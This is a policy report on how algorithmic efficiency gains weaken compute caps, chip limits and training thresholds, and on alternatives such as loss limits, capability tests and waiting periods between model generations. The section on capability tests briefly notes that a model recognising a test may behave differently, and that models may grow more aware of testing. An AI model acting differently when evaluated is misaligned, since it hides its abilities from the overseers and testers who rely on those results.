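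METR is confident that the speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". This rules out only faster growth in compute as the cause, and Anthropic's training compute still grew. Suppose, for illustration, that growing compute had supplied half of the earlier progress, or 0.5 units a year. If compute kept growing at the old rate, it would still supply 0.5 of the 1.9 units, and better methods would supply the other 1.4. Freezing compute would remove the 0.5 and probably reduce the 1.4 too, since researchers need compute to develop the methods.

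METR found no evidence that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would seriously hold up progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind several times as it received more data. The finding is also weak evidence about a company that could not add chips, because Anthropic was working without a cap.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. As a result,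 the public doesn't know how much of the acceleration came from algorithms that need less compute, and how much from better data, reinforcement learning or engineering.

### Productive staff and slower companies

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains for themselves than METR found for the company. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. According to The Decoder, the median estimate in an earlier March 2026 survey of 130 employees was 4 times, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

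Code output gives another rough measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's total output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

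A shortage of compute for experiments could explain why individual employees' gains are larger than the company's. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, a 12-fold increase in labor raises research output by only 1.85×, close to METR's figure for the whole company. But the difference could also arise because employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or because each further improvement takes more research than the last. METR's estimate therefore isn't enough to determine σ.

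### Research under different caps

A cap on individual training runs would leave laboratories with plenty of compute for research. OpenAI used half of its chips for research at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 10^28 FLOP a year, enough for 10,000 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. A company that could no longer use its chips for one giant run would have a strong reason to run such experiments instead. Barnett also thinks that strict caps could push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small models, which are the methods that would weaken a cap most.

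A cap on chips would slow research much more, but small projects could continue. The 16 H100s in MIRI's draft could repeat the two largest Kimi Linear runs, about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in total, in roughly three months, though each run would also need approval. The same chips could instead run about 400 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each generating 50 tokens a second. They could not run the much larger Kimi K3, because its parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even when stored as 4-bit numbers, which is more than the chips' total memory.

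A cap would find it harder to stop algorithmic progress now than a few years ago, because existing AI models can help with the research. A laboratory that kept its trained models and most of its chips could probably keep finding efficiencies at close to its current pace, or faster if AI takes over more of the work. If it kept only 16 H100s, it would find far fewer, because AI can suggest experiments much faster than those chips can run them.

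## How long does a fixed limit keep its effect?

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after about four years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that take 10^26 FLOP today. At the highest estimated rate, this would take just over a year. A limit meant to preserve one country's lead over another can work for longer, because better methods usually help both countries.

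### How quickly a cap loosens

Suppose efficiency grows g-fold each year. After t years, a cap of C operations buys what C × g^t operations bought at the start. The time until the cap has loosened by a factor F is therefore

t = ln F / ln g

At 3× a year, a hundredfold loosening takes 4.61/1.10 ≈ 4.2 years. The table uses the yearly rates from earlier in the report. The lowest rate comes from small models trained on public data, the 3× rate from loss, the 6× rate from combined benchmarks, and the two highest rates from catch-up progress.

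| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10× looser | Years until 100× looser | What a 10^24 cap buys after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 | 9.8 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 16× | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 × 10^29 |

Making a cap ten times lower extends its effect by only 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and by less than seven months if it improves 60× a year. Suppose a dangerous capability would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and a treaty has to keep it out of reach for ten years. At 3× a year, the cap would have to start 3^10 ≈ 59,000 times below that level, at about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

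The bottom right figure in the table is unrealistically large, at about ten times the computation that all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform in a year. The 60× rate measures how fast developers reproduce what stronger models already do, and no models of that size exist to reproduce.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that g stays constant. If the gain were 3× in the first year but its exponent then shrank by a quarter each year (3×, 2.3×, 1.9× and so on), the total gain would never exceed 3^4 = 81×, so the cap would never become a hundred times looser. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, a gain of 3× a year would become 9×, and the cap would be a hundred times looser after 2.1 years.

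It also assumes that a method helps as much at 10^24 FLOP as it does with more or less compute. But the gains from replacing the LSTM with the transformer grew with compute, so a rate of progress measured while training runs were growing may overstate progress under a cap.

Small models may also reach a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports how models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored on the AIME mathematics competition. The 32-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier scored 72.6%, the 7-billion-parameter model 55.5%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 28.9%. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

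Finally, the formula assumes every developer has the best methods known, although companies keep many of theirs secret. It also covers only training, so a developer who lets the finished model reason for longer can get more from the same cap than the table implies.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Better efficiency lets more developers reach an existing capability, and it lets the developers with the most compute reach new ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. Their model expresses performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on training:

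p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h turns dollars into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. These improvements let a developer reach the same performance with less money (the access effect) or get more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A limit set in FLOP stays the same when chips get cheaper, but more developers can then afford to train up to it.

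Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency triples each year. A developer with 10^23 FLOP can reach it in 6.3 years, and one with 10^25 FLOP can reach it in 2.1 years. But by the time the developer with 10^25 FLOP gets there, a leader with 10^26 FLOP can do what would have taken 10^27 FLOP at the start. If the leader also quadruples its compute each year, its compute advantage over that developer grows from 10× to more than 180× over the same period.

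If one developer were held to a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP, it would fall further behind the leader every year, but it would still reach today's capability in about two years.

Pilz and colleagues describe some exceptions. The leader's advantage shrinks on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A leader can also lose its advantage by publishing its model's parameters, which lets others skip the training.

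They expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest developers' models and spread later. Governments could use the time in between to prepare defences, so overseeing the largest developers should address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

A cap that applied to everyone would remove much of that warning time. Training with 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100 hours at 40% of peak speed, or $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Many companies could afford that. When better methods made a new capability possible under the cap, many developers could reach it at nearly the same time, and no larger developer would have found it first. MIRI's draft agreement partly deals with this by requiring approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

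Both effects also apply to data. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) described them for data before Pilz and colleagues applied them to compute. The same formula would describe how a cap on tokens loosens, with g as the yearly gain in data efficiency. But the 4-fold to 13-fold savings described earlier come from single comparisons, so they don't give a yearly rate.

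### Thresholds that select models for scrutiny

A threshold works as a filter if the models that most need examination exceed it. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, disagrees with Heim and Koessler about whether compute can identify those models.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities models gain at a given size. When she wrote, no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, also occur in models far below either threshold.

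Her main evidence is that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But by the 6ND rule, Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Part of the smaller model's success therefore comes from using more training data, which already counts toward a compute threshold.

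At the time, Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay and suggests thresholds that change over time. Cohere has a commercial interest in these rules, though that doesn't make her evidence wrong.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies real problems but misjudges what a threshold is for. They think a threshold only selects models for testing, and that the test results should mostly decide which safety measures a developer must take. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute, which answers the point about harms from smaller models.

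They would count only the main training run, partly because later training usually took only around 1% of the total compute. Yet they accept that improvements after the main run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, which weakens this part of their defence.

DeepSeek's R1 partly supports both sides. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks, took ten times as much. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore separates two models with similar abilities, as Hooker would predict. But o1 came out first and was probably above the threshold, so a regulator using that threshold could have examined these abilities before they spread.

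A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, with more added each year than the year before. Regulators could end up examining many ordinary models while a few efficient ones stay below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler write that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that the covered models pose little risk is a reason to raise it. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that high would have excluded most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4.

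The 10^25 FLOP threshold still works as a first filter for the most advanced models, and will keep working while leading developers train above it. It is already unreliable for models that match the abilities of those models a few months later.

### Caps meant to prevent a capability

The erosion calculation applies most directly to a cap meant to prevent a capability. How long such a cap stays effective depends on whether any model already has that capability.

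If models above the cap already have a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, then at the catch-up rates of 16× to 60× a year, a model trained under a 10^24 FLOP cap would have it in 1.1 to 1.7 years, unless small models reach their performance limit first. If someone has published the parameters of a model with the capability, others can use it immediately, and a cap on new training doesn't take that access away.

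For a capability that no model has reached, the cap would take 4 to 10 years to loosen a hundredfold at the lower rates of 1.6× to 3×. But nobody knows how far above the cap such a capability lies. The cap prevents it for 2 to 5 years if it needs ten times the permitted compute, and for 8 to 20 years if it needs 10,000 times as much.

A fixed cap can therefore delay a new capability for years, but it can't prevent it indefinitely while efficiency keeps improving. Drafters who want a permanent ban would have to lower the cap over time.

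### Chip limits meant to preserve a lead

A chip supply limit can preserve a lead even if it doesn't prevent any particular capability. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, both sides' compute grows h-fold a year and both gain g-fold in efficiency. The follower then trails by

lag = ln R / ln(h × g)

years. With R = 16, h = 4 and g = 3, the lag is about 1.1 years, or 13 months. It stays at 13 months as long as those numbers don't change, even though the follower gets better models every year.

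If efficiency grew 10× a year instead of 3×, the same sixteenfold advantage would give a lead of only nine months, because the leader itself would have been that far behind its current position nine months earlier. By the same formula, at 3× a year, a leader that slowed down by giving up half its compute would lose about three months of its lead.

The calculation fails if efficiency gains reach the two sides unequally. Scarcity might push the follower to find more efficient methods, as many people concluded after DeepSeek's success. Ho thinks the leader is more likely to find them, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. New methods also spread in both directions, so an American company can adopt what DeepSeek publishes. The follower does have a special advantage, because it can learn from the leader's models.

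### Evidence from Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies have developed AI with much less compute than their American rivals, partly because of American export controls. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

The estimate based on compute alone comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk reports that IFP found the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the American labs should lead by about 13 months, the same result as the simple formula above. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

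80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats these estimates and compares distillation to having four times as many chips. The comparison fits the formula, in which the lag depends on the logarithm of the shortage. Four times the chips would reduce the shortage from 16× to 4× and so halve the lag.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to Epoch's observed seven, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch dates models by public release, and American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which makes the true lag about nine months and leaves only four for distillation and everything else to explain. IFP also had little evidence on distillation, mainly DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. (It has a policy position too: in an August 2026 report, IFP recommended tighter chip controls and action against distillation.)

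Ho reached a similar estimate using a different method. He thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and more than a hundred times less on a mathematics test. The average saving across many abilities should be closer to the lower figure. He also notes that distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

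Others think this account gives distillation too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Brookings points to original Chinese research that American scientists recognize. ChinaTalk, by contrast, argues that laboratories following close behind save money in other ways too, because after waiting a few months they can buy the same training data and practice problems for much less.

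New restrictions may soon provide better evidence. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic says its latest safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it doubts that this will last. If distillation closes half the gap, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. But the American rule on rented chips took effect that month, so it will be hard to separate its effect from that of the safeguards.

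The size of the lag also depends on the test. In May 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and saw the gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reported. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7%, according to MeriTalk's *US-China AI Model Gap Narrows as US Leads in Data Centers* (2026). The 2.7% figure doesn't contradict Epoch's, because a difference of a few percent can represent months of work.

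### Why China is not a clean test of a cap

China's compute was scarce, but it was never held to a fixed limit. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip components for Huawei through a proxy company, despite US export controls. Together they had roughly the computing power of a million H100s. Chinese companies also buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent more abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026, rented chips made up a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models.

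If China had been held to a fixed number of chips, its lag would probably have grown, because American compute kept rising. The new rental rule may show part of this effect. ChinaTalk's model predicts that by the end of 2028, the rule will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that it actually stops.

A chip shortage also has different effects from a cap on single training runs. Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many or serve a large market. A Chinese laboratory can put a large share of its chips into one flagship model, but then has fewer left for experiments and users. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid the flagship model but leave the chips free for everything else.

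The most important difference is that Chinese laboratories follow companies that face no such limit, so the laboratories can train on American models' outputs and avoid methods already found not to work. Under a worldwide cap, no new models would exceed the limit, and this help would run out once developers had learned what they could from existing models. The Chinese record therefore probably overstates how fast capabilities would grow under a worldwide cap.

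American chip controls are evidence about limits that apply to one country. They seem to have helped preserve a lead of some months over China, although American companies also have more money and other advantages. The controls have not kept existing capabilities scarce for long. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that raised national security concerns in early 2026, within months.

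Whether a lead of that length is enough depends on what a government wants to do with it. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that none of the people Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down. A seven-month lead would disappear during a one-year pause if Chinese laboratories kept up their pace. ChinaTalk expects them to slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

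## Which changes to the rules would keep limits useful?

No single change to the rules would keep a compute limit effective indefinitely. Regulators could lower the limit every year, but if they cut it to a third each time, after about six years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would shrink to what one chip can do in a month. A ban on research into better algorithms would slow the efficiency gains that weaken the limit, though inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips. Limits on loss or capability would account for gains that a fixed FLOP limit misses, but nobody can measure a model's loss or capability before training starts.

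| Remedy | What it measures | When someone can check it | Efficiency gains it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering a FLOP limit | training operations | before, during and after training | gains in training, if the cuts keep pace |
| Restricting research | work on new methods | before training, mainly by questioning people | any that inspectors discover or deter |
| Limiting loss | errors in predicting unseen text | during training | better architectures, optimizers and pre-training data |
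| Capability tests | performance on tasks | once a trained model exists | all kinds, if the tests are good |
| Revenue or spending test | size of the developer | before training | all kinds at large companies, none at small ones |
| Waiting period | time before a new model does AI research | after training | none directly, but it slows future gains |

### Lowering the number

A limit that falls as fast as algorithms improve stays equally strict. If the compute needed for a capability falls g-fold a year, a limit that starts at C₀ has to be

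C₀ / g^t

after t years. The difficulty is choosing g. Suppose a law cuts its cap threefold every year. If efficiency really grows 6× a year, the cap still loosens twofold each year, or 32-fold in five years. If efficiency grows only 1.6× a year, the cap gets almost twice as strict each year and soon forbids models that nobody considered dangerous.

European law lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a full new law. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, the threshold loosens by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 during that wait alone.

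If regular cuts lowered the European threshold threefold each year, it would fall from 10^25 FLOP to 10^23 in just over four years. The Commission already uses 10^23 as its line for general-purpose models, so nearly every such model would then count as posing a systemic risk.

California's process is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them. New York's RAISE Act creates an office that will report each year on large developers, which at least gives lawmakers a regular occasion to revisit the threshold.

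*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement from MIRI that would allow much faster changes. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the FLOP thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The technical body would also monitor permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would give it some evidence of how fast efficiency was growing.

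However quick the process, there is a practical floor. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 10^21 operations in a month. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, cut threefold a year, reaches that level in

ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

With sixfold cuts it takes 3.9 years. After that, enforcing the cap would mean checking individual machines. Cheaper chips make this problem arrive sooner. A month on one H100 costs about $1,500 at $2 an hour. If computing power per dollar also grows 1.3× a year, as in Barnett's data, the cost of a run at the falling cap drops from $1.4 million to $1,500 in about five years.

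Limits on the number of chips would reach their minimum sooner. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this progress continued. They aren't sure that governments could monitor those computers, and think that doing so would be wrong even if they could. This is their main argument for slowing the research itself.

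### Restricting research on algorithms

Like other defenders of compute limits, MIRI chose FLOP because developers can estimate it before training. The agreement's three figures have different purposes:

- The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP sits slightly below what DeepSeek-V3 used. This leaves some room for better algorithms, since MIRI expected one or two years to pass before a treaty took effect.
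- The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't prevent their use, but it can forbid large modifications.
- Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP because 16 H100s would need about a week at full speed to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the line by accident.

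The draft would also require developers to report either their total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so they could not fit more operations under the limit by switching to shorter numbers.

These figures depend on the research ban. MIRI argues that compute tracks capability reasonably well, particularly when algorithms stop improving. Scher and colleagues add that capabilities would keep growing through better methods if only compute were limited. Required compute falls steadily, by a factor of three each year, but it could also drop suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2×, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body could plan for the steady decline but might get no warning of a sudden drop. They also worry that someone could find an approach outside deep learning that needs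 far less compute.

The ban would cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train them across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or robotics, could continue.

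Inspectors would enforce part of the ban by checking training runs. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would review the code before the run started. The list would cover data selection and generation as well as architectures, which matters because better data seems to account for much of recent progress. To enforce the ban on research itself, governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

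Enforcement would still be hard because the draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s are more than enough to repeat the original transformer experiments. A secret team could also use its new method in runs below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody would inspect the code. MIRI accepts this risk, calling it a gamble that such a run would not produce superintelligence.

AI systems that do research make the problem worse, since governments can interview a few thousand specialists but not every copy of a capable model. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence just by running. That is harder to assume now that METR has found that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. MIRI itself warns that research restrictions would be harder to verify if many people had access to AI systems that do research.

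The ban would also restrict scientific freedom far more than a compute cap does. A better optimizer could help train both a drug-discovery model and a general one, so officials would have to decide which work was too general to allow. The draft's supporters point to nuclear research, where the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private work. But courts never settled whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine. A more encouraging precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

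Scher and colleagues list further drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, new tools for authoritarian governments, and the end of the American lead in AI. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. The plan makes most sense to readers who share their view that superintelligence could cause human extinction. If the danger is smaller, a ban on teaching and publishing is hard to justify.

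### Limiting loss instead of compute

A limit on loss would apply to the result of pre-training, however few operations it took. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He published the log-perplexity, the same quantity as loss, that the company's models reach on a held-out part of its own code:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices per token | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
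|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | new results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | unknown |

(Code is more predictable than most writing, so these values are not comparable with the losses of 1.8 to 1.9 on general text in earlier sections.)

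Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody crosses until safety research reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Developers would then set the next limit. The business news site PYMNTS points out that he did not specify the first limit or a date.

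He wants to act soon because AI may transform research on pre-training, as he thinks it has transformed mathematics. OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 suddenly began to solve them. He thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up. His own data only weakly support this so far. OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in loss during 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has helped design the newest models.

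If Pachocki is right, a FLOP cap could loosen very quickly, but a loss limit would not. A developer who switched to a sparser network or cleaner text would reach the loss limit with less compute. For this reason, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute.

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different data and tests, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses gains outside pre-training, especially those from models reasoning before they answer. And nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach.

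Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to tell how far away a limit is. If the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.5, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the loss above the floor, which would take about 8 times the compute with the exponents from DeepMind's scaling law. If the floor were 0.6, the same step would remove 44% and take about 40 times the compute.

Microsoft has shown that companies can compare scores under the right conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called the shared test a special case and suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead:

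bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

If OpenAI's tokens averaged 4 bytes, a loss of 0.76 would be 0.27 bits per byte. A model that predicted the same code equally well with 5-byte tokens would have a loss of 0.95 and look worse than GPT-4. A developer could therefore evade a limit on loss per token by using longer tokens. A limit on bits per byte would prevent that, but a developer could still evade it, for example by training on less code, which would worsen the model's score on OpenAI's test without making it less capable at biology.

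Mowshowitz supports publishing the scores but thinks they leave out at least half of what matters. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the company's progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A loss limit would have treated the two models almost alike. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact, and that others point to a change of tokenizer with GPT-4o. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS.

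Another obstacle is that the actual loss appears only once training is under way. A developer can forecast the final loss from smaller runs, but outsiders would have to trust a forecast that depends on secret methods. The developer could stop training when the model reached the limit, but a model at the limit would already exist. Loss also means little, as MIRI notes, until someone connects it to real abilities, and Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

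Competitors must also agree to any shared limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept one. Mowshowitz urges Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, though he thinks securities rules may keep Anthropic from doing so until mid-December, because it has just gone public.

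### Testing what models can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. They can detect an ability whether it came from more compute, better data, distillation or long reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes laws based partly on such tests. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and independent testers would examine the models. The government could block those it found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Companies could train or deploy more capable systems only if they met matching safety standards, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*.

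A test can prevent a model's release but not its creation, so thieves could steal the model, or it could do harm inside the company, before testers finish. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing unfinished versions during training, but reinforcement learning near the end may add new abilities.

Tests can also miss a model's abilities. Testers may not find the right instructions or tools to bring them out, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested as loss falls. Finding an ability in a test is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one.

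Companies may also treat the tests as paperwork. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's proposals but doubts that lawmakers could write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. Who audits the reports and what happens after a bad result would matter more than which tests are on the list.

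Some lawmakers want a ban based on capability instead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams. Better algorithms would not loosen such a ban, but the timing problem would be most serious here, because the first test to detect superintelligence might come too late.

### Revenue and spending

A rule can also apply to developers above a certain size. The strictest duties under California's SB 53 apply to companies that both have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois also uses a revenue test.

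Company size has some practical advantages over training compute. Accountants already audit revenue, and a company knows its revenue before it starts a training run. If revenue is the only test, a company stays covered even if it learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, or puts its effort into reinforcement learning or long reasoning, which a training-compute count handles badly. The rule could also cover research and internal use of models, where much of the risk may arise.

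But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors may have no sales, and a laboratory with a rich owner may not need any. A test based on spending on AI research would cover both, although regulators would have to decide which salaries, data purchases and rented chips to count. Neither test can show regulators which of a company's models to examine.

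Efficiency gains also weaken rules based on company size, but more slowly. Such a rule would cover a new capability when the largest companies reached it, but not when smaller ones reproduced it later. It is therefore better suited to early warning than to stopping a capability from spreading, and it makes little sense as a cap.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that large laboratories can afford "armies of lawyers" and would end up writing rules that keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Exempting small companies would partly address this objection, but a fast-growing rival would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

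### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Amodei's best-known proposal addresses the speed of efficiency gains by barring anyone from using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable models for 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to "a control rod" in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from accelerating out of control. People would have time to study each model before using it to help develop the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

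Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. Amodei said it was enough to keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that the company might lengthen it. Safety and security work is exempt.

A waiting period would probably delay AI progress only modestly, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI development might accelerate. It also estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, which is three to six times the estimated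 delay from a 60-day wait. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the small gap between one AI model and the next does not.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add up to only 84 days.

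Verification is another weakness. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's wait and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research. An improvement to a training method might make a model both safer and more capable. Amodei also proposes independent evaluators inside the company. They could check records of how staff used the new model, but they would still need a clear definition of the exempt work.

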